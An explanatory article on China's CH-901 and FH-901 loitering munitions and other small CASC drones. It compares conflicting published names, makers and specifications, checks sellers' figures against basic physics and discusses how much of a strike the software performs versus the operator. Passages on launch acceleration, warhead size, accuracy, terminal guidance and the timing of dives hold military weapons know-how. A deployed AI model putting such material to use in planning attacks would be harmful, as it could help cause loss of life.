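# CASC's CH-901 loitering munition and small Caihong drones

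## The CH-901, its makers and its names

The CH-901 is a small Chinese loitering munition, a flying weapon that can circle over an area before it dives into a target and explodes. Journalists also call such weapons suicide drones or kamikaze drones. The CH-901 weighs about 9 kg and leaves its launch tube with its wings folded. It comes from the China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation (CASC), a state-owned space and weapons group. Most public knowledge of it comes from arms fairs, trade journalists and the companies that sell it, and these sources disagree even about its maker and name.

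### What a loitering munition is

A loitering munition can take off while its target is still hidden or has yet to arrive, whereas a crew normally fires a missile at a target that someone has already found, and the missile flies there fairly directly. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Development Status and Key Technology Analysis of Loitering Munition*, describe the loitering munition as sensor, shooter and ammunition in a single body. It flies to its area, waits there for tens of minutes to several hours, and then attacks. During the wait, a camera sends video over the datalink, the radio connection that also carries commands back to the drone, and an operator searches the video for a target. Most electrically powered loitering munitions fly at less than 200 km/h, according to Zhang and colleagues, because batteries store too little energy for a flight that is both long and fast.

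The idea of a loitering munition goes back to the 1980s. Zhang and colleagues put Israel's Harpy, which homes in on radar emissions, in a first generation that had no live reconnaissance and could not switch targets after launch. From about 2000, a second generation, which includes the American Switchblade, added digital datalinks that let an operator watch the target area and change the target in flight. Lin and Singer compare the CH-901 to the Switchblade in *Come see China's new hexacopters and self-detonating drones*.

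A reusable armed drone, such as CASC's CH-4, also circles and watches, but it releases separate missiles or bombs and comes home. A loitering munition is destroyed when it hits its target. *Chinese drones hailed in global market as 'sharp' weapon against terrorism* (Zhao, 2025) cites a manager at the CH-4's maker, who said that a single CH-4 in the Middle East had flown more than 3,000 hours, though this is the seller's own figure.

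The distinction between loitering munitions and drones is not always clear. Lin and Singer note that troops can also use the CH-901 purely for reconnaissance and then recover it. Large drones can also carry loitering munitions, which Zhao lists among the weapons of the five-tonne CH-9.

Zhang and colleagues also describe how engineers build folding-wing munitions such as the CH-901. A single tube stores the weapon, protects it in transport and launches it. The aircraft inside carries an electric motor, batteries, a camera-based guidance unit, a satellite navigation receiver, a flight computer, and a warhead with its fuze. The operator has a handheld terminal with its own radio. The launch accounts for much of the difficulty, because the tube has to bring a small but heavy aircraft up to flying speed over a very short distance, and the jolt strains the wings and electronics.

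### The companies behind the letters CH and FH

At least two of CASC's many academies and companies make drones. The China Academy of Aerospace Aerodynamics (CAAA), which is CASC's 11th Academy, makes the Caihong or "Rainbow" series, whose model names start with CH. Zhao writes that CAAA began work on the series in 1999, after its engineers realised that their knowledge of aerodynamics and missile design also applied to unmanned aircraft. Its products now range from small battlefield reconnaissance drones to a large stealth aircraft. Zhao does not mention the CH-901 by name, but the weapon's prefix and its place in the Caihong series suggest that CAAA makes it, and there is little reason to doubt this.

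FH stands for Feihong, the product series of Aerospace Times Feihong, a company under CASC's 9th Academy. In September 2021 its general manager, Chen Jianguo, presented the jet-powered FH-97 drone to the state newspaper Global Times, which added that the drone can carry the smaller FH-901. A year later Altair's *Zhuhai 2022* (2022) covered the next version, the FH-97A, which was displayed with an FH-901 among its weapons. Neither article states outright that Feihong builds the FH-901, but its prefix and its pairing with Feihong's drones make that very likely.

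A third CASC business, Aerospace Long-March International Trade (ALIT), sells the group's weapons abroad. Defense Update's *A New Chinese Loitering Weapon Appears in Thailand* (2022) reports that ALIT exhibited the FH-901 in Bangkok in August 2022. ARMSNET's *CH-901 (BG-201) Chinese Suicide Unmanned Aerial Vehicle (UAV)*, an entry in an anonymous online database, lists ALIT as the marketer of the CH-901 too. If so, a foreign buyer would encounter both weapons through the same trading company, regardless of how the academies deal with each other in China. This probably explains much of the confusion over names.

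### The first showing

CASC showed the CH-901 at Defence Services Asia (DSA), an arms fair in Malaysia, in April 2016. Lin and Singer call this its first public display. The US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute republished their article from the magazine Popular Science, so the date does not come from the institute's own research. The defence publisher Janes is a better source for the date because it covered the weapon at the fair that month.

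Other accounts place the debut at the Zhuhai airshow later in 2016. The mistake is easy to make because the biennial show was held that year, and *China's Military Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Industry* (Hsu, Murray and colleagues, 2013) describes it as the main showcase for Chinese drone makers since 1996.

The CH-901's presence at Zhuhai in November 2016 is unconfirmed. Popular Science's *China's New Fleet Of Drones* (2016) covers three other drones with CH numbers at the show (the large CH-5, the CH-805 target drone and the CH-500 helicopter drone) but doesn't mention the CH-901. This is weak evidence that it was absent, since a round-up of highlights could easily omit a 9 kg drone that had debuted seven months earlier. The article does describe the SW-6, a small drone with twin folding wings from the rival aircraft maker AVIC. A helicopter can release it to scout ahead and, if necessary, crash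 onto a soft target. A visitor might well have confused it with the CH-901.

The designation seems to be older than either event. People's Daily and Xinhua published photo galleries from the November 2012 Zhuhai airshow that appear to include a small Caihong drone under the name CH-901. If the captions are right, people had already seen the CH-901 when CASC first gave out details of it as an export weapon in Malaysia. The earliest solid reporting on the CH-901 still dates from April 2016.

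### A second pair of wings

In 2016 the CH-901 had one pair of wings that popped out after launch and a folding V-tail, two slanted surfaces that serve as both tailplane and fin. By 2020, according to The War Zone's *China Conducts Test Of Massive Suicide Drone Swarm Launched From A Box*, it had a folding twin tail instead and a second pair of pop-out wings. The two pairs sat one behind the other, which is called a tandem layout.

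The War Zone gives no reason for the change, but the need to fit the aircraft in a launch tube may explain it. Zhang and colleagues explain that folding wings limit the size and placement of lifting surfaces, so each part of the wing carries a heavy load and the aircraft must fly faster and use more power to stay up. A second pair adds wing area without requiring a wider tube. The War Zone calls two pairs of folding wings very common among tube-launched drones, and Zhang and colleagues' list of core design parameters has separate entries for the front and rear wings.

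ARMSNET gives another combination, tandem wings with a V-tail. Either an intermediate version existed or someone merged the descriptions of two drones. The second explanation is plausible because the entry is careless, listing the weapon's endurance as 30 hours in one field and 30 minutes in another.

The change matters when identifying a drone from a photograph. The early CH-901 has one pair of wings and a V-tail. The later CH-901 has tandem wings, but so do the FH-901 and several drones from other makers, so that layout alone is not enough to identify it.

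### One weapon or two?

Many sources write "CH-901/FH-901" as if the two were one product. A table by the Vertical Flight Society, an American engineering association, lists them in a single row, with tandem wings and "ALIT/CASC" as the maker. There is some basis for this, since both weapons weigh about 9 kg, come from the same parent group, and have looked much alike since the CH-901's redesign.

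One reason to think the CH-901 and FH-901 are two weapons is that their prefixes belong to different academies, each with its own design teams and product lines. The dates also support this view. Defense Update puts the first showing of the FH-901 at the Zhuhai airshow of 2021, five years after the Malaysian fair, and does not mention the CH-901. Altair's *FH-97 i FH-901* (2021) also reported mock-ups of the FH-97 and the FH-901 from that show, though its text swaps the two names in places and so wrongly gives the small munition two jet engines. In September 2022 Janes (2022) described a CASC video that presented the FH-901 as a new drone, although ALIT had exhibited it in Bangkok two weeks earlier and it had been at Zhuhai the year before. Even so, CASC probably would not have described a weapon on sale since 2016 as new, unless it was selling an old product under a new name.

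Zhang and colleagues also treat the CH-901 and the FH-901 as separate weapons, praising the CH-901 for its endurance and the FH-901 for its 3.5 kg warhead. They work at a research institute of China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), another state-owned arms maker, and should know the Chinese market better than most foreign reporters. But they don't work for CASC, and they cite no source for that passage.

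On balance, the evidence favours two product lines but does not show that their hardware differs. Feihong may have taken over the later CH-901 airframe and changed the warhead or the electronics, or the two teams may have independently chosen a layout that is common in the industry. None of these sources cites a CASC statement on the relation, and an ALIT catalogue showing both weapons would be better evidence than more photographs. Until the relation is settled, figures for one weapon should not be applied to the other.

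The name "FH-901" also covers more than one weapon. ALIT's display in Bangkok described a 9 kg version with a 3.5 kg warhead and a lighter FH-901A that weighs 3.5 kg in total. Defense Update adds that the weapon shown in Bangkok had a bigger warhead than the one shown at Zhuhai.

### Wrong makers and a doubtful alias

The War Zone calls the CH-901 a product of China Poly Defense. Poly is a state-owned arms trader, and The War Zone also reports that Poly exhibited at least a mock-up of a multi-tube launcher for the CH-901. Most likely, Poly offered the weapon for sale at some point and a reporter mistook Poly for the manufacturer.

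The attribution to CETC is easier to trace. In September 2020 a CETC subsidiary tested a truck with 48 launch tubes, and its video of the test spread widely. The War Zone did not know the name of the drones in the tubes and noted only that they closely resembled recent versions of the CH-901. Miller went further in *PLA Mass Drone Launcher*, an article from early 2021. He calls the CH-901 CETC's own drone and describes its propeller and warheads as part of his account of the 48-tube truck. He also credits CETC with an earlier eight-tube launcher for the CH-901, although Lin and Singer had described an eight-tube CH-901 vehicle without linking it to CETC. Later descriptions of the CH-901 repeat the claim that the 48-tube truck is its launcher. The only evidence for this in the video is the shape of the drones, and other drones share their tandem layout.

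Sources disagree about the name "BG-201". ARMSNET gives it as another name for the CH-901, but Peter Felstead, in a survey of loitering munitions for the aviation site Key.Aero in January 2023, lists the BG-201 as a separate weapon next to the "CH-901/FH-901". The reported lengths fit Felstead's list better. ARMSNET gives 0.74 m for its drone, whereas the Vertical Flight Society gives 1.2 m for the CH-901 and FH-901, a difference too large to be rounding. ARMSNET's figures may describe a different, shorter aircraft. They may also be wrong, as the entry seems unreliable. It dates the weapon to 2002 and names CASC as the manufacturer in one place and ALIT in another.

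The disagreements look like this when set next to each other:

| Source | Name of the weapon | Maker or seller given | Year given for its appearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and Singer | CH-901 | none | 2016 |
| The War Zone | CH-901 | Poly Defense | 2016 |
| Miller | CH-901 | CETC | 2018 |
| ARMSNET | CH-901, alias BG-201 | CASC and ALIT | 2002 |
| Vertical Flight Society | CH-901 / FH-901 | ALIT/CASC | 2013 |
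| Defense Update | FH-901 | ALIT | 2021 |
| Janes | FH-901 | CASC | "new" in 2022 |
| Zhang and colleagues | CH-901 and FH-901, as two weapons | none | none |

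## Stated performance of the CH-901 and other small drones

The fullest description of a flight is of the FH-901, not the CH-901. ALIT supplied the figures at the 2022 Bangkok arms fair, and Defense Update published them. No source that gives figures for either weapon reports an independent test of its speed, endurance or accuracy. Most of the seller's figures are consistent with each other and with basic physics, which is the best check available without such a test.

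### One flight, step by step

The CH-901 weighs 9 kg, light enough for one soldier to carry. It can be ready in less than three minutes, according to Army Recognition (2018), a trade news site that covered ALIT's display at a special forces fair in Jordan. By comparison, Zhang and colleagues write that the ST-35, a Ukrainian loitering munition, takes up to 15 minutes to assemble.

In CASC's 2022 video, as Asia Times describes it, the FH-901 shoots out of a mortar-like launcher and opens its fins as it leaves the tube. An aircraft can also release it, according to Majumdar in *China demonstrates new UAV capabilities*. ALIT's figures don't specify what pushes the drone from the tube. Zhang and colleagues describe two options for such weapons: a rocket booster, or a gas charge with a high-pressure and a low-pressure chamber, which smooths out the push. With either method, the drone must accelerate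 at an average of 33 times gravity to reach 100 km/h within 1.2 m of tube, about the length of a CH-901. If it leaves at 70 km/h and the propeller then brings it up to 100 km/h, the average in the tube is still about 16 times gravity.

The FH-901 flies to its patrol area at up to 180 km/h, then slows to 100 km/h and circles 100 to 150 m above the ground while its daylight and infrared camera searches for a target. It accelerates to 288 km/h in the final dive.

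The stated diving speed is hard to reach from the circling height. A weapon that starts its dive at 100 km/h must fall about 290 m to reach 288 km/h, even without air resistance. If it first speeds up to 180 km/h, it still needs about 200 m. If 180 km/h is its limit in level flight, the motor can't make up the difference, because air resistance already cancels all its thrust at that speed. Either the FH-901 climbs before it attacks, or ALIT quoted the highest speed the weapon can reach from any height. Army Recognition says the CH-901 can detect targets from 450 m, which would leave ample room for such a dive.

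The 3.5 kg warhead makes up 39% of the weapon's total weight, which is high but not implausible. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison of loitering munitions, Israel's Hero-120 has a 4.5 kg warhead and a total weight of 12.5 kg (36%), and the much smaller American Switchblade 300 has a 0.32 kg warhead and a total weight of 2.7 kg (12%).

Army Recognition lists a fragmentation warhead for the CH-901 and a shaped-charge warhead that can penetrate 10 cm of armour. A shaped charge is an explosive with a metal-lined hollow that collapses into a thin, very fast jet. Ten centimetres would not get through the front of a modern tank, although the site says it is enough to destroy tanks. In CASC's video, the FH-901 hits a tank from above, where the armour is thinnest. Ten centimetres is also modest for a 3.5 kg warhead, since common shoulder-fired anti-tank grenades weighing less than 3 kg penetrate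 several times as much. The CH-901 that ALIT showed in 2018 may have carried a much lighter charge than the later FH-901.

### Radio range and waiting time

The FH-901's datalink reaches only 15 km, although the drone can fly 100 km in its 60 minutes of endurance at 100 km/h. It covers 15 km in 5 minutes at 180 km/h, or in 9 minutes at 100 km/h, and beyond that distance the operator loses the video. The datalink therefore limits how far away the drone can strike under an operator's control, and the battery limits how long it can wait there. Zhang and colleagues list the Hero-120 with the same 60 minutes of endurance but a range of 60 km.

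Dashing to a target reduces the time the drone can wait there. If 100 km/h is close to the drone's most economical speed, flying at 180 km/h takes roughly three times as much power, so five minutes of it use as much energy as 16 minutes of circling. A drone that dashes to the edge of its radio range then has about 44 minutes of flight left, compared with about 51 if it cruises there. Dashing gets the drone there four minutes sooner but leaves it seven fewer minutes over the target, so it is a good choice against a vehicle that is about to leave and a poor one for an ambush.

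The 15 km figure also assumes open country, because Defense Update specifies a line-of-sight distance, meaning that nothing solid may stand between the two antennas. When a drone is 15 km away and 100 to 150 m up, the straight line to it from the operator rises only 7 to 10 m per kilometre, so a row of tall trees a kilometre away could block it. In a town or in hills, the operator would have to stand on high ground, raise the antenna, or accept a much shorter range.

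### What an accuracy of 2 m means

ALIT claims an accuracy of less than 2 m CEP. The letters stand for circular error probable, the radius of a circle around the aiming point that contains half of the impacts. The other half fall outside it. If the misses scatter in the usual bell-shaped way, equally in all directions, the share of shots that land within a distance r of the aiming point is:

1 − 2^(−(r/CEP)²)

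With a CEP of 2 m, half of the shots land within 2 m and about 94% within 4 m, but only 16% within 1 m. Seen from above, a tank is roughly 3.5 m wide and 7 m long, so about two shots in three would hit it somewhere. A miss of 2 m matters little against people in the open, because the injuries come from fragments.

The claim is plausible for a weapon that steers by camera. Zhang and colleagues put the error of satellite and inertial navigation in second-generation loitering munitions at less than 5 m CEP, and a camera that keeps the target in view can correct much of the remaining error. But Defense Update does not report the number of test shots, the wind speed, or whether the targets moved. Zhang and colleagues write that engineers can check accuracy by simulation during design, but the final figure has to come from repeated live shots outdoors. CASC's video of the tank cannot replace these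 tests, because the company chose which shot to show and even a weapon with a CEP of 5 m would land within 2 m about one time in ten.

### Forty, sixty or 120 minutes

Published endurance figures for the two 9 kg weapons differ by a factor of four, partly because some outlets copied each other. These include the Indian defence think tank CENJOWS (2020), the South China Morning Post (*China tests swarm of ‘suicide drones’ launched from a truck and helicopters*) and the Emirati military magazine Al Jundi (*China unveils the FH-901 suicide drone*).

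| Source | Weapon | Endurance | Top speed | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and Singer | CH-901 | none given | 145 km/h | none given |
| Army Recognition | CH-901 | 40 min | 120 km/h | 10 km |
| CENJOWS | CH-901 | 120 min | 150 km/h | 15 km |
| South China Morning Post | CH-901 | 120 min | 150 km/h | none given |
| Zhang and colleagues | CH-901 | 120 min | none given | none given |
| Defense Update | FH-901 | over 60 min | 180 km/h level, 288 km/h diving | 15 km |
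| Al Jundi | FH-901 | 120 min | 150 km/h | 15 km |
| Vertical Flight Society | CH-901 / FH-901 | 60 min | 150 km/h | 15 km |
| ARMSNET | CH-901, alias BG-201 | 30 min | 180 km/h | 10 km |

Five sources give a top speed of about 150 km/h and four give an endurance of 120 minutes, but they are not all independent. CENJOWS, the South China Morning Post and Al Jundi give nearly the same set of numbers, most likely from a single original. The 40-minute figure also seems to have a single origin. In 2020 Army Recognition covered the same Chinese procurement news as CENJOWS, and the two texts share a sentence almost word for word. But CENJOWS gives 120 minutes, while Army Recognition repeats its own 2018 sentence, which gives 40. ARMSNET copied Army Recognition's line about warheads.

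The top speeds are fairly easy to reconcile. The CH-901 may well reach 150 km/h in level flight and the FH-901 180 km/h, since the two may not share the same hardware. Some of the lower speeds are wrong. Army Recognition lists a speed range of 7 to 120 km/h for the CH-901, but a 9 kg aeroplane would need about 30 m² of wing to stay up at 7 km/h, nearly twice as much as a four-seat Cessna has. The 7 is probably a misprint for 70. Lin and Singer's minimum of 9 miles per hour (14 km/h) is hardly more believable. ARMSNET gives a cruising speed of 30 km/h in one field and 30 to 40 metres per second in another, and only the second could keep such a small aircraft in the air.

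Endurance is harder to assess, but a rough energy budget helps. Zhang and colleagues want such a drone to have a lift-to-drag ratio above 9, so that air resistance is less than a ninth of its weight. At a ratio of 9, a 9 kg drone flying at 100 km/h needs about 270 watts of thrust power. If the motor and propeller turn 60% of the electricity into thrust, the battery must deliver about 450 watts. With lithium batteries that store 220 watt-hours per kilogram, an hour of flight takes about 2 kg of battery, which is light enough to carry with a 3.5 kg warhead. Two hours take about 4 kg, and it is hard to believe that the wings, body, motor, camera and radio would fit in the remaining 1.4 kg. Slower flight or a better wing would help, and removing the warhead would free enough weight for the larger battery.

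Sales material does describe a reconnaissance version of the CH-901. Army Recognition reports that the drone can carry a camera in place of a warhead, and ARMSNET lists a parachute for the reconnaissance version only. A recoverable CH-901 with extra batteries could plausibly fly for two hours. However, no source ties the 120 minutes to that version, and the South China Morning Post gives the figure in a sentence that also describes the drone detonating. A CH-901 with a light warhead would also be consistent with the figure. An endurance of 120 minutes with a 3.5 kg warhead is doubtful, so the endurance Al Jundi gives for the FH-901 is probably the CH-901's figure, misattributed.

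The 40 minutes may be the time the drone can circle before attacking rather than its total flight time. Army Recognition writes that it can hover for 40 minutes before it swoops, and a fixed-wing aircraft can only "hover" by circling. The FH-901's 60 minutes would leave about 44 for circling after a dash to the edge of radio range, which is close to the CH-901 figure. But that figure is for a CH-901 with a stated reach of 10 km and a lower top speed, so the match may be a coincidence. An older battery would explain the 40 minutes equally well. Successive improvement does not explain the whole series, because the stated times rose from 40 minutes in 2018 to 120 in 2020, then fell to 60 in 2022.

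### The lighter FH-901A

Shephard Media's *IDEX 2025* (2025) reports that Chinese firms brought a range of loitering munitions to the 2025 IDEX arms fair in Abu Dhabi, where ALIT showed the FH-901 and the smaller FH-901A. The FH-901A weighs as much as the FH-901's warhead alone, and its own warhead weighs 0.5 kg. Shephard Media calls the FH-901A "identical but smaller", but that can only apply to the shape, because the warhead makes up 14% of the FH-901A's weight and 39% of the FH-901's.

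After introducing the FH-901A, Defense Update lists the camera, 15 km datalink, 60-minute endurance and speeds of "the weapon", which could mean the FH-901, the FH-901A or both. Judging by weapons similar in size to the FH-901A, at least the endurance figure is probably for the 9 kg FH-901. Zhang and colleagues give 15 to 30 minutes as typical for portable loitering munitions of up to 5 kg with warheads of 0.32 to 0.5 kg, a class that includes the FH-901A. The H13, another Chinese tube-launched munition at IDEX, also weighs 3.5 kg and flies for 30 minutes. However, Zhang and colleagues credit the Chinese Feidao-5 with 55 minutes at 4.8 kg, so an hour is possible for the FH-901A.

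### Small reconnaissance and micro drones

CASC's other small drones are meant to come back, with a partial exception for the smallest.

| Drone | Weight | Payload | Endurance | Speed | Launch | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CH-802 | 6.5 kg | 1 kg | 2.5 hours | 60 km/h cruising | by hand | reconnaissance |
| CH-803 | 18 kg | 3.5 kg | 5 hours | 80–110 km/h cruising | catapult | reconnaissance |
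| CH-817 | 0.85 kg | 0.05 kg | 15 min | 64.8 km/h maximum | vertical | close surveillance, attacks on people |
| FH-909 | not given | not given | not given | not given | vertical | reconnaissance, strike, supply, jamming |

The CH-802 has a high wing, a V-tail and an electric motor mounted on top of a cylindrical body. Its published radius is 30 km, which it covers in half an hour, so it could spend about an hour and a half at that distance and still fly home. The CH-803 has a forward-swept wing with small stabilising surfaces in front of it and a propeller in the nose. It lands by parachute and could watch a spot 30 km away for more than four hours. Its payload weighs as much as the FH-901's warhead, but the CH-803 can be reused, which spreads its price over many flights. Published specifications give both drones a wingspan of 3 m and a length of 1.8 m. This looks like a copying error, because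 their layouts are so different and one is nearly three times as heavy as the other.

CASC unveiled the CH-817 at Zhuhai in 2021. *Airshow China 2021* (Wong, 2021) describes a cylinder with two rotors on a single axis, which fold along the body so that the drone fits in a canister or backpack. The set includes a handheld control unit and video goggles. The drone's day-and-night camera is for troops in towns or mountains, where the view is often blocked. A soldier can also fit a small fragmentation charge. The Vertical Flight Society, which wrongly names the maker as the similarly named state group CASIC, lists a payload of only 50 g. That is about an eighth of the weight of a common hand grenade, so the charge would be dangerous mainly to people very close to it. In fifteen minutes at full speed the drone covers 16 km, or 8 km each way with no time to observe anything, so its useful range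 must be much shorter.

The FH-909, which Feihong calls a miniature aircraft, is probably far too heavy for a soldier to carry, because it has combustion engines, radar and room for cargo. *Chinese FH-909 rotary-wing UAV shows design improvements* (Kadidal, 2024) describes a rotary-wing drone with stub wings, exhausts for diesel or petrol engines, and what looks like a satellite antenna in a large cone at the front. According to a brochure from the state-owned exporter Poly Technologies, it also has a synthetic aperture radar, which can image the ground through cloud and darkness. Feihong intends it to infiltrate hostile areas at low altitude. The company showed a model in Riyadh in February 2024, and by the Zhuhai airshow later that year it had enlarged the exhausts, added more and redesigned the stub wings. Kadidal takes these changes as a sign that the design is maturing.

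## What the drone does by itself and what its operator decides

Sellers and journalists often call loitering munitions "autonomous" without saying what the machine does by itself. An attack involves at least five tasks: flying a route, finding objects, choosing one as the target, tracking it, and steering the final dive. A computer can do any of these while a person does the rest. In the CH-901 and the FH-901, software very likely does most of the flying and steers the dive, but there is no good evidence that it chooses the target.

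### What the 2023 catalogue reports

In *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue*, Watts and Bode (2023) described the automatic functions of 24 loitering munitions from around the world. The two political scientists used makers' brochures, defence ministry releases, press reports, older catalogues and social media posts, and a colleague helped them with the Chinese material. They note that they neither used the weapons nor watched tests, that the public information has gaps, and that "autonomy" means different things to different people. They also say they cannot tell whether troops use the automatic functions a weapon has.

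In their entry on the CH-901, Watts and Bode treat the FH-901 as the same weapon under a newer name. They mention Chinese media reports that the drone can attack "autonomously", but note that these reports give no technical details. Because the drone sends its operator live images and coordinates, Watts and Bode infer that a person could inspect each target before a strike, but they had no account of how a crew actually approves an attack.

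The entry dates the CH-901's first exhibition to 2012 and its first flight to 2020, which would mean CASC exhibited the aircraft eight years before it flew. It also cites a Global Times article about the FH-901 to support the claim that other drones can launch the CH-901. The entry is a useful guide to what people have claimed, but it isn't enough to establish what either weapon does.

### Flying and searching

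Automatic flight is the least controversial of the five tasks. Bode and Watts (2023), in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, the report that accompanies the catalogue, found signs of automatic navigation in all 24 weapons. Typically the operator sets an area, and the weapon flies there and circles without anyone steering it. An executive at AeroVironment, which makes the Switchblade, said the operator indicates where the camera should look and the onboard computer flies the weapon.

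The CH-901 probably works in a similar way, but the catalogue says only that an operator can fly it manually from a portable control station and that, according to Chinese media, it can return automatically. Zhang and colleagues explain that the operator of a loitering munition has to search the video, identify a target and lock onto it, and so should not have to control the aircraft's attitude at the same time.

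It is not known what the CH-901 does if it loses its radio link or satellite signal. An automatic return would suit a reconnaissance drone, but an armed drone that returned automatically would bring a live warhead back towards the soldiers who launched it. The reported return function may therefore belong only to the reconnaissance version.

The FH-901 finds objects with a camera that, according to Defense Update, also serves as its targeting system. Lin and Singer give the CH-901's camera a range of 1.2 miles (1.9 km). Neither description mentions software that recognises a tank or a person in the picture. Bode and Watts found at least eight weapons that makers or other sources say have such software, and the CH-901 is not one of them. They found references to artificial intelligence for only two, the Russian Lancet-3 and the Turkish Kargu-2.

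EDR Magazine's *DSA 2026* (2026) reports that some Chinese sources now promote the Feilong-60A, a rocket-launched munition that is not a CASC product, as able to detect and recognise targets with its own radar. No comparable claim has turned up for the CH-901 or the FH-901. This doesn't prove that they lack target recognition, but arms makers have good reason to advertise it.

### Choosing the target

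Press coverage of the FH-901 does not reliably show who picks the target. Bode and Watts found that makers of loitering munitions usually advertise an operator in the loop, a person who must choose or approve each target. A EurAsian Times article about the FH-901 described loitering munitions in general as completely autonomous and able to choose targets on their own, which is wrong for most of them. Osborn, in *Meet China’s Copycat of the American Switchblade Mini-Drone*, was more careful, noting that Global Times had not said whether the FH-901 had any autonomy. Asia Times wrote that controllers guided the drone onto a tank in CASC's 2022 video.

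Manufacturers' claims about autonomy can mislead. STM, the Turkish maker of the Kargu-2, advertised "autonomous and manual modes" in 2018. In 2021 a United Nations panel described the Kargu-2 as a lethal autonomous weapon in a report on the war in Libya, and STM then began stressing that an operator controls every strike. Bode and Watts think the company changed its language but left the technology much the same. They also quote the political scientist Michael Horowitz, who points out that "autonomy" in such advertising often means correcting the weapon's flight towards a target that a person has already picked.

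The CH-901's camera, its live video and the description of the 2022 strike are all consistent with an operator choosing the target. The Chinese reports of "autonomous" attacks by the drone may well refer to attacks of this kind. It is still unclear whether the software also has a mode in which it chooses targets itself, and neither photographs nor a short video could rule that out.

### Tracking and steering

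Zhang and colleagues describe how a loitering munition generally attacks once it has locked onto an image of the target. The guidance unit measures the direction from the weapon to the target, called the line of sight, and how fast that direction is turning. It passes both values to the flight computer, which can steer by a rule known as proportional navigation:

turn rate of the flight path = N × turn rate of the line of sight

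N is a fixed number, usually between 3 and 5. The rule works because two moving objects will collide if the distance between them shrinks while the direction from one to the other stays the same. If a truck drives off to the left, the line of sight turns left. The weapon then turns left several times as fast, until the line of sight stops turning and the weapon is back on a collision course. The computer can do this without identifying the target. It only has to keep recognising the same patch of the image, which is far easier than telling an army truck from a civilian one.

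No source identifies the steering rule used in the CH-901 or the FH-901, but a computer probably steers the dive. Zhang and colleagues put the delay in operator control at up to 1.5 seconds for loitering munitions developed between 2000 and 2015. At its stated diving speed of 288 km/h (80 m/s), the FH-901 could travel up to 120 m before an operator's correction took effect. An operator steering by hand could therefore hardly achieve the 2 m accuracy that ALIT claims.

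The radio link is another reason to think the drone can guide itself at the end of its dive. The link needs a clear line of sight, which the drone is likely to lose as it descends. Even with no hills or buildings in the way, the curve of the Earth would hide the last 8 m of the descent from a 2 m high antenna 15 km away. A drone that needed its operator until impact would often fail just before it hit.

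How well the tracking works is unknown. Smoke or trees can break the lock, and when two similar vehicles pass each other, the tracker may switch between them. The seller's accuracy figure doesn't cover either case.

### Calling off an attack

Most of the 24 weapons in the catalogue reportedly have an abort function, which lets the operator stop a strike if, for example, a civilian walks into the area. The CH-901's entry doesn't mention one. If the drone does have an abort function, its usefulness depends on how long the dive lasts.

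The FH-901 circles at 100 to 150 m. A vertical dive from 150 m at a constant 80 m/s takes:

150 m ÷ 80 m/s ≈ 1.9 seconds

This is the minimum time from that height, because the drone starts more slowly and must accelerate. From 100 m, the same calculation gives 1.25 seconds. A shallower dive takes longer because the path is longer and gravity speeds the drone up less.

The link can add a delay of up to 1.5 seconds, and the operator takes about one second to react to something unexpected. Together, these delays can use 2.5 seconds of this time before the drone begins to respond. The following figures are for a dive from 150 m and ignore air resistance and motor thrust.

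| Dive | Time to impact | Time left after 2.5 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical, 288 km/h throughout | 1.9 s | none |
| Vertical, starting at 180 km/h | 2.4 s | none |
| Vertical, starting at 100 km/h | 3.4 s | 0.9 s |
| 30° below horizontal, starting at 100 km/h | 6.8 s | 4.3 s |

In the third case, the drone is about 50 m above the ground when it receives the command. A turn at five times gravity would move the point of impact by roughly 20 m. This might save someone standing next to the target, although fragments could still reach them. A command that switched off the fuze would work faster, but no source says that the CH-901 or the FH-901 accepts one.

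The delay on the FH-901's link may be much shorter than 1.5 seconds. With a delay of 0.2 seconds, the operator would have 0.7 seconds left in the fastest dive, which is still too little to pull up. In a steep attack, the operator therefore can't reliably call off the strike once the dive starts. The operator has to check the surroundings before then, because anyone who appears afterwards probably can't be saved. A shallow dive leaves a real chance to abort, but it gives the people below more warning and hits a tank's thin roof less directly.

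### The CH-817's automatic functions

CASC makes more specific claims for the CH-817, its 850 g micro drone. According to Wong, the drone can use its camera turret to fly between preset waypoints, avoid obstacles and track "selected threats". The word "selected" suggests that a soldier marks the person or vehicle first and the drone then keeps it in view. The handheld control unit and video goggles are consistent with this.

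Wong does not report how small or fast-moving an obstacle the drone can avoid. Its top speed is 18 m/s, and thin wires are hard to detect with any small camera. It is also unclear whether the tracking function can guide the drone all the way into a target when it carries its explosive charge. If it can, the CH-817 would divide the work between drone and operator much as the FH-901 probably does, except that its target would usually be a single person. People are harder to tell apart in an image than vehicles, and it is hard to determine from a camera image whether someone is a fighter or a bystander, or is trying to surrender.

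### The swarm test of September 2020

Much of the CH-901's reputation as a swarm weapon comes from CETC's test of the 48-tube truck, although the drones in that test only resembled the CH-901.

The War Zone describes a video in which drones launch from tubes on a truck and another launches from a tube fixed to a helicopter. A second helicopter drops a whole tube, and a drone then comes out of it. Up to 11 drones fly in formation while a person directs their movements on a tablet. Their cameras search the ground and close in on mock targets.

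One person with a tablet can't steer 11 aircraft separately, so software must have kept the formation together. That justifies the word "swarm" in a modest sense. But keeping a formation has little to do with choosing what to attack, and the footage doesn't show who picked the mock targets. It shows only 11 drones in formation, though the truck can hold 48. CETC had already flown nearly 120 small drones together in June 2017 and 200 later that year. The tubes, the truck and the helicopters were new, and they made the system look closer to a usable weapon.

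An anonymous military insider told the South China Morning Post that the drones were at an early stage of development and that the PLA had found their artificial intelligence too slow to react. The insider said the PLA also worried about how to keep an enemy from jamming the drones' communications. These remarks are six years old and come from one person, who would not identify the drones in the test, so it is unclear whether they apply to the CH-901.

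But the complaints were still current in 2025. Zhang and colleagues, who work for CETC themselves, list weak resistance to jamming among the main problems of loitering munitions. They add that software still makes poor decisions in complicated surroundings, so an operator has to step in most of the time, which prevents the use of large swarms. If an operator needs ten seconds to examine and approve each target, approving targets for 48 drones takes eight minutes, and a vehicle at 60 km/h can drive 8 km in that time. An army can add operators, launch fewer drones or let the software choose targets. The last option needs the fewest operators, which is why swarms put more pressure on human control than single drones do.

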